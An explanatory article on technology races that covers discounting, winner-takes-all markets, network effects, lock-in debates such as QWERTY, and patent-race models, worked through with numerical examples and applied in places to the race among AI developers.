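# Being First: Winner-Takes-All Markets, First-Mover Advantage and Hyperbolic Discounting in Technology Races

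## What is gained by being early, and what by being first?

In a technology race, several firms, laboratories or states work towards the same invention or product, and their rewards depend at least partly on the order in which they reach it. Economists have modelled these races since the 1970s, at first mostly with patents in mind. The competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence has since given the subject a much wider audience.

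Developers in a technology race have two reasons to hurry. A developer may simply want the reward sooner, as most people would rather have a sum of money this month than next year, or may want to get it before a rival does. The theory of discounting deals with the first motive. It includes hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to be very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. The economics of winner-takes-all markets and first-mover advantage deals with the second. In a winner-takes-all market, the top-ranked competitor gets all or nearly all of the reward even if its margin is small. First-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share that comes from entering first. The two motives look alike from outside because both produce haste, but a developer who hurries only because of a rival would slow down if the rival did, and an impatient one would not.

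In a race, an event's temporal location, or position in time, has two parts. The date is how soon the event happens, regardless of what rivals do. The rank is its place in the order of arrival.

### A month's delay, alone and against a rival

Suppose a firm has no rivals and is certain to win a prize worth 100. If each month of waiting reduces the prize's present value by 1%, the firm loses about 1 by finishing a month late.

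Now suppose the firm has a rival, meaning another party whose arrival changes the value of the firm's own arrival. The two are equally good and on course to finish on the same day. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and a coin toss settles a tie, so each expects 50. If only one slips by a month, it gets nothing and loses the full 50. If both slip by a month, they still tie, and each loses about 0.5. The same delay therefore costs a firm a hundred times as much when it slips alone as when both slip. Without a rival, a firm would have to be 70 months late, nearly six years, to lose 50 from the delay alone.

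The example also shows how a race can run faster than any of the racers would like. Suppose each firm can finish a month earlier by spending 10 on overtime and skipping some tests. A firm with no rival would not do this, because it would spend 10 to gain 1. But if its rival keeps to schedule, a firm that rushes wins the whole prize a month early and ends up with about 91 instead of 50. If its rival rushes, a firm that keeps to schedule gets nothing, while one that also rushes gets about 40. Each firm therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which each side does its best given what the other does, is for both to rush. Each then ends up with about 40 instead of 50, and neither has moved ahead. Economists call this preemption, which means acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival cannot act first.

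In real contests, a month's delay usually lowers a firm's chance of winning without eliminating it, and the runner-up usually gets something. The loss from finishing behind a rival is therefore smaller than in a race where a month's delay forfeits the whole prize, but the loss from finishing later is almost the same.

### Present value and the hazard rate

The 1% in the example is a discount rate, the proportion by which a reward loses present value for each unit of delay. The present value of a later reward is the amount which, received now, a person or firm would accept in its place. Under exponential discounting the rate is constant, and a reward A that arrives after t periods at a discount rate r has the present value

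PV = A / (1 + r)ᵗ

With A = 100 and r = 1% a month, the value is 99.0 after one month, 88.7 after a year and 49.8 after 70 months.

Someone who discounts at a constant rate never reverses a preference just because time passes. A person who discounts at 1% a month, given a choice between 100 on some date and 102 a month later, will wait for the 102 whether the date is tomorrow or ten years away, because each extra month of delay shrinks both sums by the same factor. Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a study of how much a nation should save, considers a rate that is higher for the first fifty years than afterwards. People in 1928 would then compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate, and the two generations would want different things.

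*Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender 2022) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson, who made the constant discount rate standard in 1937, recommended it for its simplicity and usefulness. It became a norm of rationality only after Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who keep reconsidering a plan will continue to endorse it only if they discount at a constant rate. Others may change their minds predictably, and a trader could in principle profit from that.

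Waiting is also risky when the reward may vanish in the meantime. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) converts into a probability of about 11%. Suppose a change in the law might abolish the lone firm's prize, with this same hazard rate. A perfectly patient firm would then value a prize one year away at about 89, almost the same as an impatient firm would value a certain one. A firm that is both impatient and at risk would value it at about 79. Hazard and impatience reduce the prize's value in the same way, so an observer who sees only the firm's haste cannot tell them apart.

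A rival whose speed is unknown is also a hazard, because each month there is some chance that the rival wins the prize. Unlike the hazard of a change in the law, this one may rise or fall with what the firm does.

### Does the date matter in itself?

Philosophers have asked whether it is reasonable to care when a benefit comes, apart from risk and other practical matters. A pure time preference is a preference for having something sooner merely because it is sooner. Those who reject it hold a view called temporal neutrality, which Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defines as attaching no significance in itself to where in a life benefits and harms fall. Brink quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak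 imagination. John Rawls agreed with Sidgwick on this, and *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* presents the doctrine as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians.

Ramsey had earlier been less stern about discounting the future. In an after-dinner talk reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he said that the world would one day cool and everything die, but that the "present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

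A temporally neutral person can still have good reasons to want something sooner. Sidgwick allowed for two: the present is more certain, and a person's capacity for happiness may change. Brink adds that someone who spends more on the prime of life because the same money buys more happiness then is still being neutral. The chance of dying before a reward arrives, which the hazard rate measures, is a reason of this kind.

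Interest is another. Ramsey took care to separate the discounting of money from the discounting of enjoyment. Anyone who can borrow and lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can always exchange one for the other, however little they care about dates. Then there is growth. People who expect to be richer later will get less out of an extra pound at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) combines growth and pure time preference in a formula that economists use widely:

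discount rate on goods = δ + σg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With σ = 1 and growth of 2% a year, a person with no pure time preference should still discount goods at 2% a year. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of experiments in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* and insisted on separating time preference from other reasons for discounting, such as expected growth. They also found a "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that different studies had inferred.

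The choice of δ has large effects over long periods. In their work on climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus used 3%. At Stern's rate, a benefit of 100 a century from now counts as about 90 today, and at Nordhaus's as about 5. The Stanford entry applies both rates to a very simple economy in which investment returns 5% a year. The best policy is to save 40% of output at Nordhaus's rate and 98% at Stern's, which the entry calls outlandish. This illustrates a standard objection to neutrality, that if the future is endless and counts in full, the present generation owes it nearly everything. William Cline, another climate economist, used a δ of zero but a σ of 1.5, which expresses more concern for equality between poorer and richer generations. The best policy in the same economy is then to save 67%. That is still more than any country saves, but it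 weakens the objection by showing that the 98% figure depends on a lower concern for equality as well as on a low δ.

For individuals, the dispute is about consistency as much as patience. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene imagines an experimenter who offers one cookie now or two tomorrow, and then one cookie in seven days or two in eight. Many people would take the single cookie now but wait the extra day for two next week. A temporal neutralist thinks the first choice is a mistake because nearness alone swayed it. Most economists would accept that choice and object only to the combination, because they think a day's wait should count the same whenever it falls. On a permissive view, which Callender has defended, neither the first choice nor the combination is irrational. Callender has also argued that almost no real person has pure time preferences,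 because people age and expect to die, so an argument against such preferences applies to almost no one. Greene replies that neutralists object to any preference that rests even partly on nearness.

Most racing firms can ignore this dispute. The philosopher John Broome, in a passage Greene quotes, pointed out that there are sound reasons to discount things people buy and sell, and that one can consistently do so without discounting anyone's well-being. A firm that discounts a sum of money by 1% a month may only be allowing for interest and risk. The philosophical question matters when the outcome is a cure or a catastrophe, and when the people affected are not the ones who choose the speed.

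### Why rank is different

None of these arguments applies to rank. If the discount rate in the example is zero, so that both firms are perfectly patient, the lone firm loses nothing by being a month late, but the firm in the tied race still loses 50. Brink's own account explains why a neutralist should accept this, since it allows timing to matter when it goes together with something that changes the size of the benefit. Arriving second makes the prize smaller, so a neutralist has an ordinary reason to mind.

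Rank therefore matters only through the rewards others attach to it. A patent office, a crowd of customers or a government decides, on purpose or not, how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. If the first to arrive receives W and the second L, two tied rivals each expect half of W + L, and falling behind lowers that by half of W − L. With prizes of 100 and 0 the loss is 50, with 60 and 40 it is 10, and with 50 each it is nothing, so the firms would again have only the date to consider. Some racers also enjoy winning for its own sake, but that enjoyment can be included in W. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states competing to build superintelligence, similarly finds that a mutual pause becomes stable more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller.

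The two kinds of loss also affect others differently. When the lone firm is late, nobody gains the 1 it loses, and its customers wait an extra month. When one of two tied firms is late, its rival gains the 50 it loses. Finishing a month earlier can therefore make the world better off, but a firm can move up in the order only if another moves down.

### Why the argument is now about AI

AI developers give both reasons, sometimes in the same essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a reason to care about the date. He also considers rank when he proposes a coordinated slowdown, arguing that it would let developers take more time over safety without giving up their commercial advantage or the lead of the United States. Two months later, in *We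 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Anthropic had by then put off training its next model by at least six weeks. At a discount rate of 1% a month, a six-week delay reduces the value of a prize of 100 by about 1.5. But the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and against a rival three months behind, six weeks uses up half the lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which makes sense only when the delay is measured against the lead.

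Gan's model of three competing laboratories also separates what a laboratory gains by arriving earlier from what it gains through better odds of winning the prize. Unlike the race in the example, the model includes the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's stake, whichever of them caused it. That risk is the main reason people with no money in this race worry about its speed.

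*AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) observes that the executives have been warning about the danger while trying to win. A firm can consistently do both, because in the example each firm does best to rush, but each would be better off if both were held to the schedule. At the end of November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for common limits within hours of one another, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios report. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. If he is right, the request is also about rank, since the rules would leave the leaders with fewer small competitors.

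## Why does one competitor sometimes take almost the whole market?

In the two-firm race above, the winner got 100 and the runner-up got nothing by assumption. Real markets can produce rewards nearly as lopsided because of how people make, sell and use products. Several mechanisms turn a small lead into a large one. The lead may be slightly better quality in one market, and more customers or an earlier patent application in another.

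### Cheap copies and high fixed costs

The economist Sherwin Rosen described the simplest mechanism in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Suppose a thousand towns each have a singer who fills a 100-seat hall every night, and listeners everywhere would pay 10p more to hear the best singer than the second best. On stage, the best singer can earn at most £10 a night extra for being better, because she can sing in only one hall. Once anyone can copy a recording for almost nothing, she can reach all 100,000 listeners with the same talent. Even if the second best gave recordings away, the best singer could charge just under 10p for hers, sell one to everybody and earn nearly £10,000.

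Rosen thought that stars are more talented than other performers, but by much less than their earnings suggest. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, reports that this is still disputed. In Adler's own theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others who know it too. If slightly more people happen to have heard of one of several equally good singers, newcomers therefore have a reason to pick that one. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, adds that a few sellers can take a large share of earnings even without cheap copying, and that small differences in quality may then not produce large differences in pay.

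In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the argument beyond entertainment. They argued that markets in which pay depends on relative performance had spread to law, medicine and corporate management, partly because better communications let the best performers serve more people. They also thought such markets attract too many contestants, because entrants consider their own chances of winning but not how their entry lowers everyone else's.

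High fixed costs combined with low running costs help the larger firm even when its product is no better. A firm that spends £100 million developing a program and £1 on each copy has an average cost of £11 with 10 million customers and £51 with 2 million. At a price of £20, the larger firm makes £90 million, which it can spend on the next version, while the smaller one loses £31 on every customer. The smaller firm can keep selling its existing program at any price above £1, because it has already spent the development money, but it cannot pay for a successor. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur notes that Alfred Marshall saw this problem in the Victorian era. Marshall showed that one of several firms with falling costs would eventually win, but could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start".

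### Learning by doing and user data

Firms also get better at making a product, and make it at lower cost, as they produce more of it. Economists call this learning by doing. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by a fifth each time its total past output doubles. A firm that has made eight times as many units as its rival has doubled its output three more times, so its unit cost is about half the rival's (0.8³ = 0.51). It can charge less, sell more and learn faster. The lead shrinks if the rival can hire the leader's engineers or copy its methods.

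Users' experience can improve a product in a similar way, and Arthur thinks this partly explains why petrol cars beat steam cars. In North America, one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam cars of 1896 to 1898. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. This makes steam a plausible alternative, but it is weak evidence that steam would have been better, because the study was estimating the performance of a car nobody had developed.

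Online services learn from their users more directly. A search engine records which results people click, so with more users it can rank results better, and better rankings attract more users. But each extra click improves the rankings less than the one before. To halve the typical error in an average estimated from clicks, a search engine needs four times as many clicks. A search engine with four times as many users therefore has a real advantage on rare queries, where errors are large, but hardly any on common ones. AI developers collect data from users too, though it is less clear how much this protects a lead.

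### Network effects

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it, which gives newcomers more reason to join. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes three sources of these effects. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer is more useful when many people own the same kind, because programmers then write more software for it. A car from a popular brand is easier to maintain because more mechanics have experience with it.

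Katz and Shapiro model firms with identical products and costs, whose customers must decide what to buy before they know how many others will buy it. The price a firm can charge is

price = A + v(n) − z

A is what the most eager customer would pay for a product nobody else used, v(n) is the extra value of a network with n expected users, and z is the total number of units that all firms sell. Suppose A is £10, sales are measured in millions, and production costs nothing. A network of 6 million users adds £8 to the product's value, and one of 11 million adds £12. If customers expect two incompatible firms to share the market equally, each sells 6 million units at £6 and earns £36 million. If customers expect one firm to dominate, it sells 11 million units at £11 and earns £121 million, and its rival cannot sell anything at a price above zero. Either expectation comes true, even though the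 firms are identical.

Early customers influence what later ones expect, so firms have reason to fight for them. In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta measured how much network effects concentrate a market by comparing the concentration their model predicted with and without those effects. According to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, they found that consumers' beliefs about how the market will develop can determine which product wins.

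Network effects are harder to measure in sales data, because a product may be popular simply for being good. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) cite an estimate that up to 30% of the leading spreadsheet's price in the late 1980s was due to its existing users. They warn that such estimates may mistake unmeasured quality for a network effect. A study of home computers reduced this problem by comparing places, and still found that people were more likely to buy a computer when others nearby had one.

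### Switching costs and exclusive rights

Switching costs are the money, time and trouble it takes to change suppliers. They preserve a lead but rarely enlarge it by themselves. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a firm with many captive customers gains more from charging them a high price than from cutting the price to attract new ones. Economists call such a firm a "fat cat". Its smaller rivals then win most of the new customers, and market shares drift back towards their former levels. A market with switching costs can still tip to the larger firm if that firm also has lower costs, because it can then afford to undercut its rivals.

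Firms may also pass the profit from captive customers back to them in advance, as a discount for joining. Suppose that switching costs a customer £20, any firm can enter, and £1 from a customer next year is worth 90p now, allowing for delay and the chance that the customer leaves the market. In the simplest model Farrell and Klemperer describe, newcomers sell at £18 below cost and established firms at £2 above cost, which is the most they can charge without losing anyone. The £2 a year that a firm later earns from each customer is worth £18 in advance, so the discount uses up all the profit and being early brings no extra. Farrell and Klemperer think that customers usually do less well than this, and that switching costs on balance tend to raise prices and profits.

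In most countries, patent law gives the exclusive right to the first inventor to file an application, and an independent inventor who files a day later gets none. Patents and secrecy can also strengthen a network effect. A rival to Microsoft's Windows needs programs that run on it, and intellectual property makes it hard to build a system that runs existing Windows programs. But controlling a technology too tightly can lose the market. Sony's Betamax video recorders cost more than those using the competing VHS format, which had been licensed to more manufacturers, and VHS won most of the world's market.

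### How chance can pick the winner

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how a small lead grows in a market, leaving out prices and strategy. Two new products, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever product is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose half of the buyers get a value of 10 from product A and 6 from product B, the other half get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a product adds 1 to its value. If 12 people have bought A and 9 have bought B, a buyer who prefers B values A at 6 + 12 = 18 and B at 10 + 9 = 19, and still chooses B. When A leads by 4, this buyer values the two products equally, and we can assume they choose B. When A leads by 5, A is worth more even to buyers who prefer B. The market has then tipped, because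 everyone chooses A and each sale increases its lead.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on a fair coin. Let d be A's lead and T(d) the average number of further adoptions before one product locks in. Each adoption moves the lead to d + 1 or d − 1, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(5) = T(−5) = 0

The solution is T(d) = 25 − d². The chance that A wins is (5 + d)/10.

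| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average further adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 24 |
| 2 | 70% | 21 |
| 3 | 80% | 16 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |

If two products start level, the market locks in after 25 adoptions on average. If lock-in happens at exactly the 25th adoption, the leader is ahead only 15 to 10. Every later buyer then chooses the leader, so by the thousandth adoption it is ahead 990 to 10. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes without knowing the order in which they arrived could predict that one product would take nearly the whole market, but not which one.

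The table also shows the advantage of entering first. If A makes two sales before B appears, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. With a head start of five sales, A wins before B arrives. Measurement is needed to find out how long real pioneers keep their lead.

The better product can lose. Suppose that buyers who prefer B now get 12 from it instead of 10, so that B is worth more on average. They buy A only once it leads by 7, while buyers who prefer A still buy B once it leads by 5. A nevertheless wins five times in twelve. Once A has won, a subsidy for B may not help much, because the amount needed to win back even the buyers who like B best grows by 1 with every sale of A. Arthur (1983) calls this a razor edge for governments, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the product that was dominant.

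The model's buyers do not think ahead, and Arthur found that buyers who try to predict what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. But the model's products also have no owners. A firm that owned B could pay the first few buyers to take it, and the owner of the better product could usually afford to pay more. Chance therefore probably matters most for conventions that nobody owns, such as which side of the road people drive on or which way clock hands turn. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands run anticlockwise, a design that clockmakers had abandoned by about 1550.

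### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys to keep the typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs without typebars soon made the layout unnecessary. One rival keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

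David credits QWERTY's survival to touch typing, which its pioneers taught on Remington machines from the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to know the layout employers used. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. By 1905 the main makers of other designs were offering QWERTY too. David concluded that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system". He cited Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's 1932 layout became fast enough to repay the cost of their training within ten days.

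Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy experiments were biased at best, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on an MIT website, and a properly controlled government study in the 1950s gave no support for paying to retrain typists. However, a 1980 review cited in *Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards* estimated that Dvorak users were 15% to 20% faster in short copying tests. People who learn an unusual keyboard may be keener typists to begin with, so comparisons between existing users are weaker evidence than a controlled trial.

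Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, challenges the idea that the QWERTY layout was an accident. Typebars jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession, so Kay counted how often neighbours would have risen one after the other on an 1896 Remington typing *A Tale of Two Cities*. This would have happened about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 14 with an alphabetical layout and once in 27 with Dvorak's. QWERTY was an excellent design for the machines of its time. That is compatible with David's account, in which the layout spread in the 1890s just as the technical reason for it was disappearing.

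The dispute involves two claims, that markets lock in, so that a product keeps its position because others already use it, and that they lock in to the worse product. For typewriters, Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case against the second claim, because David's main evidence was poor. But if QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, its survival doesn't prove lock-in either, since people would have little reason to change.

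Farrell and Klemperer answer by considering new typists, who have nothing to unlearn. If these typists will spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY makes them 5% slower, choosing it lowers their earnings by about 1%, so sharing a keyboard with everyone else must be worth at least that much to them. The calculation depends on how inferior QWERTY is, but Farrell and Klemperer add that many people believe Dvorak's layout is better and still do not adopt it. Video recorders offer clearer evidence of lock-in. VHS won almost everywhere, but Betamax had reportedly won in Mexico as of 1991, which is hard to explain by quality alone.

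Experiments also give little support to the claim that markets settle on worse products. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is a mild test, though, because laboratory participants don't have to abandon years of training. David later replied to the critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, arguing that lock-in has subtler implications for policy than they had supposed.

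If a market locks in to one product, a firm has reason to pay for early customers, whether or not the best product wins. Everyone else has reason to care whether the winner is worse than its rivals, because that determines whether the race is a good way to choose a product.

### What keeps a market from tipping

Some buyers use several products at once. In Arthur's model, a buyer who took both A and B would add 1 to each product's total and leave the lead unchanged. Many people carry more than one credit card and many shops accept several kinds, which weakens the largest card network's advantage. In the early days of the American telephone, the dominant Bell company refused to connect calls to independent local companies, and some customers subscribed to both Bell and an independent.

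Differing tastes slow a market down. If buyers get 10 from their favourite product and only 2 from the other, lock-in requires a lead of 9 and takes 81 adoptions on average instead of 25. Tastes can prevent tipping altogether when the benefit from other users levels off. If only the first three adopters of a product add to its value, its advantage can never exceed 3. That is too small to outweigh a difference in taste of 4, so the market settles near an even split. Similarly, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different cotton. One machine was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, while the other could handle more kinds.

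When competing products are compatible, their users form a single network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, full compatibility leaves only one equilibrium, in which firms with equal costs have equal market shares. A firm with a large network or a good reputation therefore tends to resist compatibility, even when customers and firms together would be better off with it. Small firms tend to want it, sometimes even when it would make society worse off. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. They favour careful public policy to encourage compatibility.

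Limited capacity makes it harder for a leader to take the whole market. The best singer can fill only one hall a night, and hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. If each earlier adopter in Arthur's model subtracted 1 from a product's value instead of adding 1, every buyer would choose the product that was behind once the other led by 5. The lead would never exceed 5, and each product's market share would approach one half.

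A market that has tipped may open up again when a new generation of technology arrives. Farrell and Klemperer cite research on computing which found that effective competition for the whole market occurs only in rare "epochs". In personal computers, control of the dominant standard passed from IBM to Intel and Microsoft. DVD players entered homes that already had a VHS recorder because people could keep both. Laser discs had failed earlier, partly because they could not record. An established product can carry its lead into the next generation if the new version works with the old. The first American standard for colour television was incompatible with black-and-white sets, which could not show colour broadcasts even in black and white, and the regulator soon replaced it with one that they could receive.

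## How does a race for one prize change the speed of the racers?

The two firms in the opening example knew when they would finish and only had to decide whether to rush, but researchers rarely know when a breakthrough will come. A larger team has a higher chance of success in any given month, though a rival with a smaller team may still get lucky and succeed first. At the end of the 1970s, economists built this luck into the standard model of a patent race. They can use the model to work out how much of a firm's speed comes from wanting the prize early and how much from wanting it before a rival.

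### The basic patent race

Suppose a firm spends x a year on research and succeeds at a hazard rate h, which rises with x. Its rivals together succeed at a hazard rate a. Whoever succeeds first wins a prize worth V, and the race ends. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, treat the firm's place in the race as an asset with a value v. At a discount rate r, the asset must return rv a year to be worth holding. It costs x a year to keep, it gains V − v if the firm wins, and it loses v if a rival does. So

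rv = −x + h(V − v) − av

and therefore

v = (hV − x) / (r + h + a)

The rivals' hazard rate a is added to the discount rate r, so it lowers the firm's value just as extra impatience would.

Now let the prize be 100, the discount rate 5% a year, and h = 0.1√x, so that a firm must spend four times as much to double its hazard rate. A firm with a hazard rate h then spends 100h², and its place in the race is worth 100(h − h²) / (0.05 + h + a). It does best to speed up until a little more speed no longer raises this value, which happens when

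(1 − 2h)(0.05 + h + a) = h − h²

With two equal rivals, a equals h, and the solution is h = 0.348. Each firm spends about 12.1 a year, and one of them succeeds after about 1.4 years on average. Each place in the race is worth about 30, and the two together are worth about 61.

If one owner had both laboratories, it would not care which of them succeeded. It would spend about 1.8 a year on each and wait about 3.7 years for a success, and the pair would be worth about 73. Racing therefore lowers the two firms' combined value by 12. Even a single laboratory with no rival would be worth 64, more than the two racing firms combined.

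Racers hurry both to get the prize sooner and to finish ahead of their rivals. Changing the discount rate separates these two reasons, because it changes only how much the first one matters.

| Discount rate | Joint owner's yearly spending on each laboratory | Each rival's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost nothing | 11.1 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 12.9 |

A perfectly patient joint owner, like the lone firm in the opening example, has no reason to hurry, but perfectly patient rivals still spend 11.1 a year each. That is more than nine-tenths of what they spend at a 5% discount rate, so almost all of their speed comes from competing to be first.

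Whether an extra rival makes each firm spend more on research depends on how firms pay for it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays a single sum at the start, and found that each firm spends less as the number of firms grows. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model so that firms keep paying until one wins, as in the formula above, and found the opposite. In the example, adding a third firm raises each firm's yearly spending from 12.1 to 16.4. If firms paid once at the start instead, it would lower each firm's payment from 12.4 to 10.8. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning in both versions, but when firms pay by the year, it also makes their payments likely to end sooner. In both versions, the first discovery comes earlier with three firms than with two.

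### When is the extra speed worth having?

Loury found that too many firms enter a race and each spends too much, because firms, like the contestants Frank and Cook described, ignore the harm they do to their rivals' chances. For both conclusions, Loury assumes that the winner's prize equals the whole value of the discovery to society. Grossman and Shapiro make the same assumption when they note that firms in patent races spend too much on research.

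The assumption often fails. A new drug is usually worth more to patients than its maker can charge them, and other inventors may build on it. Suppose the discovery in the example is worth 100 to the winner and something more to everyone else. After subtracting both firms' research costs, society does better with the race than with the joint owner if the total value is above about 236. Between about 236 and 554, the race is better than joint ownership but still wasteful, because the two rivals move too fast. They move at the right speed if the total is about 554, and too slowly if it is higher.

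These sums include only the cost of research, not any danger that the work creates for everybody. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that danger to this kind of race.

### When a small lead ends the race

In the basic model, a firm that has done research for years is no closer to success than one that has just started, so no firm is ever ahead. In the first model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's hazard rate instead rises with the time it has spent on research. The prize is large enough for one firm to make a profit, but both firms would lose money if both carried on to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

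The later firm gives up at once, however short the head start. If both firms kept going, their prospects would improve with experience, and the leader would be the first to reach the point where it would break even by staying in the race against a rival that also refused to quit. From then on the leader would stay, and the follower would have to quit because it would still lose money by continuing. Both firms can work this out at the start, so the follower has no reason to pay for years of research that it would abandon. This holds even though success is partly luck and the follower's chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

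Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Otherwise, the rival affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage. Which of the two wins depends on how much each values the prize, their discount rates and how efficiently they make progress. So when a firm works at a comfortable pace with no competitors, others may have wanted the prize but judged that they could not catch up.

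### How a follower can get back in

A follower stays in the race if it has some chance of overtaking the leader, which economists call leapfrogging. Secrecy can give it that chance. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms advance in steps, and each sees its rival's past progress but not its current move. Suppose that in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 10, take two steps at a cost of 30, or stop. The prize of 100 goes to whichever firm is further ahead at the finish, and a coin toss settles a tie. When the leader is one step from the finish, the firms behave as follows.

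| Follower's distance behind | Leader | Follower | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | takes two steps | takes two steps | 20 | 20 |
| One step | takes two steps 40% of the time, otherwise one | takes two steps 40% of the time, otherwise gives up | 70 | 0 |
| Two steps or more | takes one step | gives up | 90 | 0 |

A follower one step behind has to be unpredictable. If it always gave up, the leader would save money by taking a single step, and the follower could then draw level with a double step, spending 30 to win half the prize. If it always sprinted, the leader would sprint too, and the follower would spend 30 and win nothing. A larger prize makes level firms start sprinting further from the finish, but it has no effect once the gap is two steps. The sooner firms can see each other's efforts, the closer the model comes to the earlier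 result, in which any lead is decisive, so secrecy prolongs the race in this model.

Luck can have the same effect when research has stages. A firm that starts later may finish the first stage before its more experienced rival, which may then quit. Grossman and Shapiro studied a two-stage race in which firms can also vary their spending. With the earlier numbers, and with each stage as hard as the single stage was before, each firm begins by spending 3.1 a year. When one finishes the first stage, it raises its spending to 5.5 and the other cuts back to 1.6. The follower still has about a 17% chance of winning. If it catches up, both firms raise their spending to 12.1.

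Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always outspends the follower in their model and that both speed up if the follower catches up, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower more to gain. Taking the lead can make a firm speed up because it is closer to the prize, or slow down because its rival is weaker. In their simulations, the firm that fell behind never increased its spending, and it was most likely to quit when the prize was small or the fixed costs were large. Harris and Vickers reached similar conclusions in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where effort rises as the gap narrows.

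Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants anonymously in a series of step-by-step races like the one in the table, except that each firm also learned something from the other's research. On average, participants put in the most effort when level, less when leading and the least when following. In theory, when one participant starts ahead, the follower should drop out and let the leader finish cheaply, but these races still wasted money. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Daniel Zizzo, in which leaders did not invest more than followers. People seem to become discouraged when they fall behind, but more slowly than the theory predicts.

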